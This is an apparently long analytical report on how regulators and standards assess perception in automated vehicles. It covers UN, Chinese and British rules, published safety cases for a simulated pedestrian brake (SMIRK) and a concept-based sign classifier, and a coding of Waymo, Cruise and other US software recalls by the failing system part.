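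The UN regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the underlying 1958 agreement of it on 30 July 2026. It will count as adopted six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the parties object. It will take effect on adoption, except in countries that have objected or given notice that they will not apply it yet.

The two texts exist because countries certify vehicles differently. Under the UN regulation, according to Inside Global Tech, a type-approval authority reviews the safety case. The global regulation also provides for a designated assessor, which suits countries without type approval, such as the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) invited comments on the draft.

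According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the global regulation requires the manufacturer to have a safety management system with documented processes, trained staff and clear responsibility for safety. The manufacturer must validate the vehicle in simulation, on a test track and on real roads, and combine the results in a safety case that covers the entire driving task. After the vehicle enters service, the manufacturer must keep monitoring and reporting its performance. UN News (2026) adds that simulation tools and other test environments must meet strict credibility criteria, and that each vehicle must store safety-relevant data.

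The UN requirement on perception closely resembles the EU's. The draft of the global regulation that Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) discusses requires the system to "detect and respond to objects and events" relevant to its driving. The draft did not prescribe any technology or set objective, quantitative performance requirements, so it contained no minimum detection range, accuracy or miss rate. The final changes to the UN regulation before the vote did not add one either. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) summarizes those changes as concerning numbering, wording, data recording and the fallback when the system can no longer drive.

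The negotiators argued about which objects a system has to treat as road users. In May 2026, the organization Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs, the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts asked whether a system would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question. Any test of concept accuracy would raise the same problem, because the examiner can't count misses until somebody has decided which objects the system should register.

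### Guidance on evidence

A guidance document dated 13 November 2026 is meant to help manufacturers and authorities apply both texts consistently. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its topics include performance in normal, critical and failure situations, test environments, the structure of the safety case and monitoring after deployment. Perception is not listed as a separate topic. An earlier draft, which GlobalAutoRegs summarizes in *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), used a table to show the regulatory text alongside explanations and examples.

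The hardest term to apply is "competent and careful human driver", the standard an automated vehicle has to match. One proposal for the guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs summarizes, describes it as a general, technology-neutral comparison. A manufacturer could compare its system with a model of a reference driver or with standards for good driving behaviour, and the guidance would not favour either approach. The manufacturer would have to explain its choice and take national differences into account. The choice could matter a great deal for perception, because a reference driver who notices a cyclist within one second sets a time limit for the system, whereas a rule about keeping a safe distance can be met by any means.

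Monitoring in service relies on safety performance indicators, which measure how safely the fleet is driving. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on two of them, using a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832 at separating crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are good results for measures that are simple to compute, but both describe the car's position relative to other vehicles. If a system misses a cyclist and happens to pass her at a safe distance, neither indicator will change.

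An authority could also ask for perception indicators, such as how late the system first registered each pedestrian. The general approach does not prevent a manufacturer from including them in its safety case. But two manufacturers could define "registered" differently, and the authority would then have no common scale for comparing their results.

### Why the drafters avoided fixed pass marks

The session report in GlobalAutoRegs describes the preference for safety cases over fixed pass/fail tests but does not give the reasons for it. Other documents indicate some of them. The European Commission says it requires documentation from manufacturers in addition to tests because automated driving systems are complex. Gardner describes the global regulation as technology-neutral and intended to support innovation. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated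 Driving Systems* (2026) also lists innovation as an aim, along with a high level of road safety.

Leaving out a pass mark also made international agreement easier. In March 2026 the international carmakers' association OICA praised the outcome for bridging the two UN agreements and their different certification regimes. To set a pass mark, negotiators would have had to settle on one set of targets, roads and weather for all the countries in both agreements. They did agree on a detection distance for motorways in Regulation No. 157, but the argument over that figure alone took more than a year.

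Public criticism has been mild so far. Holzer, in *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles*, calls the driving-skill requirements "manageable", which implies that they are not very demanding. The lack of objective, quantitative requirements, which Sidley notes, would be a practical problem in the United States, where the law requires federal vehicle safety standards to be stated in objective terms. A manufacturer there could not certify its own compliance with a standard whose result depends on an assessor's judgement.

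Japan has raised the objection most relevant to perception. In an October 2026 paper, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs, it proposes examining whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements. It credits these systems with flexible responses to traffic and lower costs, because they depend less on detailed maps. But it points out that their decisions are hard to inspect or reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the root cause of an accident. Japan suggests identifying the issues and then discussing possible requirements before amending the rules.

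The Japanese concern shows a weakness in technology neutrality. The manufacturer of a modular system can argue in its safety case that the system detects cyclists in time, because it can measure when each cyclist enters the list of objects. The manufacturer of an end-to-end model may have only the car's behaviour as evidence. If the authority accepts that, the modular manufacturer has little reason to volunteer its detection errors, but if the authority requires detection evidence from both, it is no longer neutral between the designs. The new rules leave each authority to handle this case by case.

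A working group on event data recorders may bring some improvement. Its proposed mandate, also summarized in GlobalAutoRegs, includes a draft proposal for recorders in automated vehicles and an extension of the data they store. The group could add the objects a system had registered before a crash to that data, but the mandate does not require this.

### Great Britain and China

Under Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the vehicle as a whole must be capable of travelling autonomously "safely and legally". The government must publish safety principles that aim for at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers. The Act contains no separate test of perception, but ministers could add one through regulations, which set the detailed requirements for authorization. Gardner expects the new UN rules to help bring automated vehicles into use in the United Kingdom.

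China published its first mandatory standard for automated driving systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026) reports that it covers cars and goods vehicles that drive themselves, with or without a person ready to take over, but excludes automatic parking. It will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A March outline in IGARR's *China* (2026), which predates the final publication, lists a safety-case assessment and conformity tests among the methods, but no separate perception test. The voluntary standard that GB 44721-2026 replaces had no chapter on perception either, according to the contents list in Code of China's *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024). China's delegate told the UN working group in January that the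 national rules build on the draft global regulation and add more detailed provisions, so the conformity tests may well be stricter than the UN's. The rules probably let manufacturers choose the sensors, since Global China EV's *Lidar mandate in China's first L3/L4 self-driving standard for 2027 debunked* (2026) reports that the June draft did not require lidar.

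## Two published safety cases for a perception component

European and United Nations rules leave it to manufacturers to argue that their systems perceive well enough. Manufacturers seldom publish these arguments in full, so outsiders can rarely see how a goal such as "the car will not hit pedestrians" becomes a numerical requirement for a camera and its software. Researchers have published two example safety cases for single perception components. One covers a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator, and the other covers a traffic-sign classifier tested on photographs. Neither system has been used on a road, but both safety cases disclose their requirements and test results in enough detail for others to check.

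### From a vehicle requirement to a component requirement

Industry standards supply the procedure for such arguments. The five most relevant ones cover different causes of harm.

| Standard | Subject | Separate validation of perception | Numerical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in hardware and software | No, only general tests of components against their specifications | For random hardware failures, not for misperception |
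| ISO 21448 | Insufficient performance without a fault | Yes, as a step before tests of the integrated system | None; developers set and justify their own |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components | Yes, where perception uses AI | None; developers set and justify their own |
| ISO 34502 | Test scenarios for ADS | Partly, through scenarios that disturb perception | None for perception |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous vehicles | The case must cover perception, but developers choose the evidence | None |

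Under ISO 26262, developers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could avert it. The rating determines how rigorous the development must be, and it also applies to the components that must fulfil the safety requirement. The standard assumes that the vehicle's specification is safe and covers only departures from it.

ISO 26262 treats every violation of a requirement as an error to remove, which works badly for perception. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In one of the paper's examples, a system must detect pedestrians within 50 metres and locate them to within 1 metre. No current perception system can meet such a requirement every time, and intensive testing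 will always turn up more violations.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, deals with these imperfections, which it calls functional insufficiencies (ISO, 2022). They include incomplete specifications and components that perform too poorly even though nothing has broken. For systems that drive without constant supervision, the standard suggests breaking down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into performance figures for its components. Werling and colleagues object that it "stays vague on how to accomplish that". A new edition of the standard reached the working-draft stage in July 2026.

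ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers derive requirements for an AI system from the safety requirements allocated to it, a definition of its possible inputs, safety analyses and weaknesses found in operation. The published edition (*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, 2024) has sections on testing AI components, designing thresholds and using quantitative targets. But according to the introduction to the August 2024 draft, ISO could not set detailed requirements for an acceptably low risk because the applications are so varied and the technology changes so quickly. In February 2026, ISO marked the document for revision.

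Even with ISO/PAS 8800, the step from vehicle to component is still unresolved. Werling and colleagues point out that the standard starts from performance figures already derived under the two older standards. Nolte and colleagues found the same gap.

Neither ISO 34502 nor UL 4600 sets a maximum miss rate for perception. ISO 34502 sorts the causes of dangerous scenarios into disturbances of perception, traffic and vehicle control. Perception disturbances include low sun behind a pedestrian and spray on a camera lens. The criterion is whether the vehicle avoids the collisions that a competent and careful driver would avoid, so a test can disturb perception and still assess only the vehicle's behaviour. UL 4600, an American standard, lists the topics that a safety case has to address, including perception and machine learning. A developer could comply with any miss rate that it could justify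 to an independent assessor.

BMW's engineers fill the gap with statistics. In a simplified example, a car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and it brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. The engineers estimate the miss rates as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, which allows for the chance that a sensor with no recorded misses will fail later. The car fails to brake if two or more sensors miss at once, which has the probability

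*p* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

or about one in 91,000. To support the same estimate by watching only the car's behaviour, testers would need about 100,000 successful stops without a failure. Testing the sensors separately therefore cuts the data needed by a factor of 100, which is a strong practical reason to measure perception even if the aim is only to predict behaviour.

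The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If something blinded all three in one encounter out of 10,000, the true failure rate would be about ten times the estimate, and 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of containing no such event. The BMW method has a separate step for analysing these shared failures, but their frequency is much harder to measure than the miss rate of one sensor.

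### The six stages of AMLAS

Both safety cases draw on AMLAS, a method for the "Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems" that a programme at the University of York published in 2021. It accompanies the development of a trained component in six stages:

1. **Scoping.** Developers describe the system and its ODD, and decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements the component has to fulfil.
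2. **Safety requirements.** They translate these into requirements on the component, such as a maximum miss rate.
3. **Data management.** They specify what the data must contain, then collect separate sets for training, internal testing and final verification.
4. **Model learning.** They train the model and check it against the requirements with the internal test data.
5. **Model verification.** They test the model on data that had no influence on its training.
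6. **Model deployment.** They integrate the model into the system and test whether the whole still meets its safety requirements.

Each stage ends with a written argument, and these arguments together form the safety case for the component. The method produces 34 documents, data sets and other items of evidence. Stages 2 and 5 amount to a separate test of perception, and stage 6 adds a behavioural test.

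AMLAS assumes that the requirements given to stage 1 are correct, so a perfect AMLAS case can still rest on a wrong requirement. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) also criticizes AMLAS for focusing on the development phase. An authority that relies on monitoring vehicles in service, as the new UN rules do, would need further evidence after the sixth stage.

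### SMIRK: an emergency brake in a simulator

SMIRK is a driver-assistance function that brakes for pedestrians. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues developed it with several Swedish companies and describe it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). They published the software, the images and the complete safety case. SMIRK's operational design domain (ODD) is a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, at speeds up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

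Radar first detects an object ahead. If the time to collision is below four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network trained to detect pedestrians. A "safety cage" then checks any detection using an anomaly detector, which rejects images unlike those used in training, and simple rules, such as that pedestrians do not fly. The car brakes only if the detection passes these checks.

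The top requirement is that SMIRK brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" covers missed pedestrians, which the team rated as very severe but easy to control, because the driver can still brake. The "only if" covers needless braking, or "ghost braking", which is less severe but almost impossible for the driver to counteract.

For the camera component, the "if" becomes a requirement to identify every pedestrian whose time to collision is below four seconds, according to the radar. The "only if" becomes a requirement to reject input that does not resemble the training data. The team then set numerical limits for both, including a maximum miss rate of 7% within 50 metres and at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres. At 70 km/h a car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre range of most of the limits.

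These limits trace back to the top requirement, but Borg and colleagues did not derive them from an acceptable number of collisions. They took the 93% accuracy in the table below from an example in the AMLAS guidance and used earlier research to set the limits for misses and false detections. They then checked in simulation that the system worked. The tolerance for misses also fits a car whose driver is watching the road. In an ADS, a miss rate of 7% would need a different justification, because no driver would be there to brake.

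### What the image tests found

The team generated its images by script, using eight human figures that each appeared in 616 scenarios. It reserved three figures for verification: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers who had not developed the model ran the final tests on 208,884 images.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
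| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the cage, the detector produced too many false detections. The cage rejected all the cubes and pyramids that the detector had mistaken for people, but it also raised the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The requirement has to include both the false-detection rate and the miss rate, because a developer can improve either one by letting the other get worse.

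The safety case concludes that SMIRK with its cage meets every requirement, but this is doubtful for the one in the last row. Under that requirement, 99% of sequences must contain no more than one miss, so at most 1% may fail, but the results section applies a limit of 3%. The measured failure rate of 2.3% passes only under the 3% limit.

This row matters because a single missed image delays the response by a tenth of a second, while a run of misses can prevent the car from braking at all. If the misses had been independent, only about 0.4% of sequences would have contained two or more. The misses may have clustered partly because the cage keeps rejecting any object it has rejected once.

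The results also depend on what the team counted. The first row is a percentage of all images, including those without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%. A detection counts as correct if the overlap between the predicted box and the true box is at least half of their combined area. A poorly placed box around a real person counts as a false detection, even though the car should brake. The 23 false detections left after adding the cage were probably all of this kind, since the cage had rejected every cube and pyramid.

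The cage caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres, where braking is most urgent. Borg and colleagues describe children as the most difficult group, but 2,546 of these misses involved the construction worker. The training images contained no construction worker, so the anomaly detector probably rejected him as unfamiliar. If he appears in a third of the close images, as the scripted scenarios imply, the system missed him in about 9% of those images. That is above the 7% limit, although the average miss rate for all three human figures is only 3.2%.

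### What the driving tests found

The simulated driving tests missed this problem, which the perception test revealed when its results were broken down by type of pedestrian. The team ran 25 scenarios with pedestrians, then repeated them with small random changes to distances, speeds and other values. Four of the 25 involved the construction worker, and the car avoided him in all four and in their varied repeats. But eight runs are too few to show that the problem is absent. If the system failed to recognize him in 9% of approaches, all eight would still succeed almost half the time.

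The driving tests also exposed a problem that the image tests could not. In two of the 25 scenarios, the car hit the pedestrian even though SMIRK began braking as soon as the radar reported a time to collision below four seconds. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. The car had about a second before impact but slowed by only 0.01 metres per second. Either the radar reported the pedestrian late or the brakes responded late. The team measured the delay from the radar's report to the brake command, so that figure would include neither delay.

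The safety case covers only the camera component. Its limits apply only to objects the radar has detected, so a pedestrian the radar missed would not count as a miss. The simulator also gave every pedestrian the same radar signature, and Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results.

They admit several other gaps. The system with its cage struggled with partly visible people, finding only 78% of pedestrians at the edge of the image. The anomaly detector was so unreliable at close range that the team disabled it within 10 metres. The requirements exclude people sitting or lying on the road. The simulated scenes contained only what somebody had scripted, so they included hardly any of the bins, signs and shadows that the model might mistake for a person on a real road.

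### A traffic-sign classifier with a layer of concepts

SMIRK's network outputs a box marked "pedestrian" without showing which features led to it. Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, use a design that makes such features visible. Their classifier is part of a hypothetical motorway assistant that hands control back to the driver when it recognizes a roadwork sign. They present a line of argument for this component, whereas SMIRK has a complete safety case.

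They address the problem that a label such as "roadwork" does not specify what makes a sign a roadwork sign. Developers show a network thousands of labelled photographs and measure how often it answers correctly, but it may have learned to rely on other features of the pictures, such as the background.

A concept bottleneck model divides the task between two networks. The first converts the image into a list of yes/no concepts, and the second chooses the label from that list alone. Costa de Araujo and colleagues defined 43 concepts in five groups: main colour, border colour, shape, number and symbol. A roadwork sign is white and triangular, with a red border and a construction symbol. A yield sign has the same colours and is also triangular, but it has no symbol.

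This allows more detailed requirements. An ordinary classifier can have a minimum recall for roadwork signs (the share of them that it finds) and a minimum precision (the share of its "roadwork" answers that are correct). The concept model adds a minimum recall for each of the four concepts in images of roadwork signs. The safety argument includes all six minimums but doesn't give values for them.

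The team trained both kinds of model 50 times on a public dataset of German traffic signs with 43 classes. The concept model's average accuracy was 97.34%, against 99.06% for the ordinary network, so it made 2.8 times as many errors. Its recall for roadwork signs was about two percentage points lower on average. The best ordinary network missed no roadwork signs, while the best concept model missed one, which it classified as a yield sign because it had not detected the construction symbol.

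In return, the developers could see why the concept model had failed. They could also find errors that its labels did not reveal:

| | All concepts right | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Label right** | 12,288 | 57 |
| **Label wrong** | 0 | 285 |

The 57 images are component-level examples of hidden misperceptions. In one, the model correctly recognized the end of an 80 km/h limit but reported a red border that was not there, possibly because the background was dark. Testing the concepts found 342 faulty images, compared with the 285 that testing only the labels would have found.

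The zero is less impressive than it looks, because each type of sign has its own combination of concepts and the second network only has to learn which label goes with each combination. The developers also assigned concepts to each type of sign rather than to each photograph, so a roadwork sign whose symbol is hidden by snow would still carry the label "construction symbol". The first network could therefore recognize the whole sign and output the matching combination without detecting any of the features separately. Costa de Araujo and colleagues acknowledge the related difficulty of telling whether a model has learned each concept when the concepts usually occur together.

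### Measuring how wrong a concept list is

The team proposes ranking errors by severity using the Hamming distance, the number of entries in the concept list that would have to change to make it correct. In the worst example, the model mistook an ice or snow warning for a "keep right" sign, with a distance of 7. The photograph was badly degraded, and the high distance helped to identify it.

But the distance does not measure how dangerous an error is. The roadwork sign misread as a yield sign has a distance of only 1, since 42 of its 43 concepts were right. It is also the one error that would have stopped the assistant from handing control back before a construction zone. A measure of severity would have to weight the construction symbol more heavily than, say, the border colour.

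A further proposal is to check the list for contradictions while the car is driving. For example, every sign must have exactly one main colour, exactly one shape and at most one border colour. These rules catch a priority sign for which the model reported neither colour nor shape. Such checks cannot detect a coherent description of the wrong object, however. They do not catch the missed roadwork sign, because white, triangular and red-bordered is a consistent description of a yield sign. They would not catch the ice warning either, since the model described a plausible blue, round sign with an arrow.

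### Information that leaks through the concepts

The argument for concept models assumes that the label depends only on the concepts. This assumption can fail even if every concept is accurate. The first network produces scores between 0 and 1, not a yes or no. Suppose it gives "triangular" a score of 0.95 for roadwork signs and 0.80 for yield signs. Both scores correctly mean yes, but the second network could use the difference to tell the signs apart, even when the first had missed the construction symbol. Researchers call this information leakage. An examiner who checked only whether each concept was right would not notice it.

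Costa de Araujo and colleagues respond by rounding every score to 0 or 1 before passing it on. They believe the rounding may explain part of the loss in accuracy, because earlier work found that concept models perform best with unrounded scores. Developers therefore have an incentive to leave the scores unrounded, which keeps the leak.

Rounding closes the main route but may leave a narrower one, because the team trained the second network on the first one's predictions, including its mistakes. If the first network regularly predicted a red border on one type of sign that has none, the second could learn to use this mistake to identify that sign. This may explain some of the 57 images that were labelled correctly despite wrong concepts. Training the second network on the true concepts would prevent it from learning to use such mistakes, but might make it less accurate when the first network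 gets a concept wrong.

A regulator could test for leakage by manually changing a concept and observing the output. If switching off "construction symbol" does not change the label from "roadwork" to "yield", the label depends on something other than that concept. Manalu and colleagues applied the same idea in their edited-text experiments on driving models that write out their reasoning.

### Concepts missing from the list

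Another problem with a fixed list is that developers can include only the concepts they have thought of. The model has to describe a sign with an unfamiliar symbol using the same 43 concepts, and might describe it as a plain triangle. All the listed concepts could be right and the description would still omit what matters. The problem gets worse as the task gets harder. Costa de Araujo and colleagues expect pedestrians to be much harder to break down into concepts than traffic signs, because a person's features are subtle.

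One response is to let the model develop extra concepts that nobody has named. Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, tried this on photographs of birds. With 112 named concepts, the model misidentified 19.9% of the birds. Adding 144 unnamed concepts reduced this to 17.7% and made the named concepts slightly more accurate. Sawada and Nakamura also generated heat maps of the image areas the concepts were based on, and found that these could match the concepts' meanings. For certification, however, the unnamed concepts reintroduce the leak, because the decision can depend on concepts that an examiner cannot check.

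Another response is to make the list much longer. Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Driving through the Concept Gridlock*, used a language model and existing scene descriptions to compile 643 items, such as a photo of a car driving on a highway. Their system scored how well each camera image matched each item, then used the scores to predict steering and the distance to the vehicle ahead. On mostly motorway recordings, its average distance error was about a quarter that of a comparable network without concepts, but its steering error was more than 20 times that network's. It also received the car's recent speed, steering and following distance directly, so its predictions did not have to depend on the concepts. The later case of Motional's test car covers concept layers inside a planner.

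Developers can also extend the list as they learn. ISO/PAS 8800 provides for this by making weaknesses found in operation a source of new requirements. This helps only if somebody notices the omission, and developers have no reason to look for it if the vehicle behaves correctly anyway.

Models that describe a scene in ordinary language avoid a fixed list, but they are harder to fit into the standards. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines large language models in vehicles and finds the existing solutions under ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete. It focuses on how long these models take to respond and on whether their behaviour matches human values. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the matching of human values in only a few short sections.

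The analysis also separates the assurance a model's provider can give from what a vehicle maker can add. This division affects the perception evidence. SMIRK's developers trained their detector from scratch and could document every image, as the third and fourth stages of AMLAS require. The traffic-sign team started from a network that others had trained. A manufacturer that buys a large vision-language model may know little about its training data, and would have to get that evidence from the provider or rely more on its own tests of the finished model.

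## United States recalls: which part of the system failed

The developers of SMIRK and of the traffic-sign classifier counted their components' errors image by image. The nearest public equivalent for robotaxis on American roads is the defect report a manufacturer files when it recalls its software. These reports describe real failures in traffic, usually in a few sentences. From some of them, a reader can tell whether the system failed to perceive something or perceived it and responded wrongly.

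### How a software recall works

Because the United States relies on self-certification, no federal authority had to approve Waymo's software before its robotaxis carried passengers. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and remedy it, even if the vehicle complies with every federal standard. The report form, called Part 573 after the federal regulation that requires it, has fields for the number of vehicles, the defect, its cause, the chronology and the remedy.

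Waymo owns its robotaxis and updates their software itself, so it can carry out a recall without involving dealers or other owners. It has often finished the repair before filing the recall report. In a recall over collisions with gates and chains, Waymo had updated every affected car by 26 December 2024, but NHTSA received the report only on 12 May 2025, according to the agency's summary in *Software may cause vehicle to hit roadway barrier* (2025).

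NHTSA can ask for more information after a manufacturer reports a recall. When Waymo reported in May 2026 that its cars might drive into flooded lanes, it had only restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps. NHTSA told the company to describe the permanent remedy in an amended report. Manufacturers may also have to file eight quarterly progress reports, as NHTSA reminded Waymo after an earlier recall.

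NHTSA can also open an investigation, as it did after a media report that a Waymo car drove past the front of a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Waymo later recalled 3,067 vehicles, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). It had updated all of them by 17 November 2025. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that update had failed, because most of the known violations happened after it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

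NHTSA also plans a rule on assessing ADS performance (RIN 2127-AM99). The plan involves tests of behavioural competencies, meaning abilities a tester can observe in traffic, such as stopping for a school bus or obeying a police officer. As of late 2026, the rule is still only planned, so manufacturers do not yet have to pass such tests. If NHTSA adopts them, they will probably resemble the EU's scenario tests and assess perception only through the vehicle's behaviour.

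### Coding the stated causes

The table below codes each recall by the part of the system that the defect description blames:

- **Perception:** the system failed to recognize something, or gave it a wrong property.
- **Prediction:** the system wrongly forecast another road user's movement.
- **Planning:** the system had registered what mattered but responded wrongly or gave it too low a priority.
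- **Map:** missing or wrong map data contributed.
- **Other:** the description names a different cause.
- **Not stated:** the description covers only what the vehicle did.

A recall can have more than one code, because more than one part of the system can fail. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo wrote that a car "may slow but not stop in response to detecting" a flooded lane, so the recall is coded as a planning failure. Even that code is uncertain, because the car may have detected the water but misjudged its depth, which would be a perception failure.

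The collisions with gates and chains show why the rule does not infer causes from behaviour. KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* reports 16 collisions between 2022 and 2024, none causing injury. NHTSA says in its summary only that the software may cause such collisions. A car that hits a chain may have failed to detect it, or may have detected it and treated it as harmless.

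The school-bus recall is a borderline case. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars stopped or were stopping for the bus, then drove on before the bus turned off its lights or retracted its stop arm. Waymo also mentions features that keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles. This suggests that the planner decided to leave, although the system could also have lost track of the lights.

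| Reported | Company | Vehicles | What happened | Stated cause | Code | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Pony.ai | 3 | The ADS shut down and the car hit a road divider | False alarm from a diagnostic check | Other | Software |
| August 2022 | Cruise | 80 | Crash while turning left across oncoming traffic | Wrong forecast of the other car's path | Prediction | Software |
| April 2023 | Cruise | 300 | Car hit the back of an articulated bus | Wrong forecast of the bus's movement | Prediction | Software |
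| November 2023 | Cruise | 950 | Car dragged a pedestrian after a collision | System mistook the type of collision | Perception | Software |
| February 2024 | Waymo | 444 | Cars hit a pickup truck under tow | Wrong forecast of the truck's movement | Prediction | Software |
| June 2024 | Waymo | 672 | Car hit a utility pole | Low "damage score" for the pole; no road edge on the map | Perception, map | Software and map |
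| May 2025 | Zoox | 270 | Collision with a car in Las Vegas | Wrong forecast of that car's movement | Prediction | Software |
| May 2025 | Waymo | 1,212 | Cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers | None | Not stated | Software |
| December 2025 | Waymo | 3,067 | Cars moved off too early from stopped school buses | Apparently linked to features for not blocking priority vehicles | Planning (probable) | Software |
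| May 2026 | Waymo | 3,791 | Cars could enter standing water on faster roads | Car slowed but did not stop after detecting the water | Planning | At first, limits on driving in bad weather and a map update |
| June 2026 | Waymo | 3,871 | Cars entered freeway construction zones | Wrong priority "and/or" failure to recognize the zone | Perception, planning | Software and operational changes |
| November 2026 | Waymo | 4,488 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | Closed lanes improperly recognized | Perception | In development; no freeway driving until then |
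| November 2026 | Waymo | 4,488 | Collision after a car lost sight of an officer directing traffic | None | Not stated | Software |

The Pony.ai, Cruise and Zoox rows are examples in which the company named a cause. The table cannot show how common each cause is across the industry, because Cruise and Zoox also recalled vehicles for other faults, including unexpected braking. The Waymo rows were not selected by cause.

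Prediction is the stated cause in four rows, and it is not always separate from perception. In Waymo's case, described in *Ads software error may cause crash* (2024), the system "may inaccurately predict the movement of a towed vehicle". Two robotaxis had hit the same pickup truck, which a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle. The truck's position, size and type could all have been correct in the list of objects, but a test that included the concept "vehicle under tow" might have revealed the problem.

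### The utility pole

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling over at low speed in an alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. Nobody was hurt. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo explained that such a collision could occur only if four conditions held at once:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no "hard road edge" between it and the driveable surface.
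2. The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would react to and avoid.

Waymo does not define the damage score. It presumably estimates how much harm hitting an object would do, so that the car can drive over a plastic bag but not into a pole. If so, the system detected the pole but gave it too low a score. A test of detection alone would have counted the pole as a success. A test of classification might have done the same, but the report does not say what type of object the system took the pole for.

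The first and last conditions matter because a road edge on the map or a rubbish bin beside the pole would have kept the car clear despite the wrong score, hiding the error. The production dates in the report go back to March 2022, so Waymo's cars may have given many poles scores that were too low and still driven safely past them. Nobody can tell from the report how often this happened.

A behavioural test would have exposed the fault only if somebody had thought to include a pole inside the road, with no mapped edge, no other obstacle nearby and a reason for the car to drive towards it. An examiner who could read the damage score directly would have needed only a varied set of poles. This is the best argument for a separate perception test in any of Waymo's recalls, but it depends on the examiner knowing that the score exists. A standard list of concepts such as "pedestrian" and "red light"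 would not include this score. The examiner would also have to know the score below which the planner ignores an object, which is specific to Waymo's software.

Waymo changed both the software and the map. Adding a road edge to the map removes the first condition, so the map update alone would probably have prevented this collision, even if the perception system still misjudged the pole. Waymo had updated all 672 vehicles by 6 June, four days before it filed the report. It entered "NR" ("not reported") as the cause, although its description of the defect is unusually informative.

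### Closed freeway lanes

The November 2026 recall over closed lanes followed an attempt to fix much the same problem. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned construction zones. In May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the system put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, did not recognize the construction zone, or both.

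Waymo states that the cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" the closure signs. It does not specify whether the fault in the Bay Area was in perception, planning or both. Its safety committee restricted freeway driving after the May events until the company could identify and address the root causes, but the cause field in the report is blank.

The June software update addressed both possibilities by improving the recognition of construction zones and raising their priority relative to other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one, which limits the harm if the first two changes fail. Waymo began returning its cars to freeways on 25 June.

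*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that eight closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software again on 6 November, but three days later three cars entered lanes closed off with cones. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway driving nationwide. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

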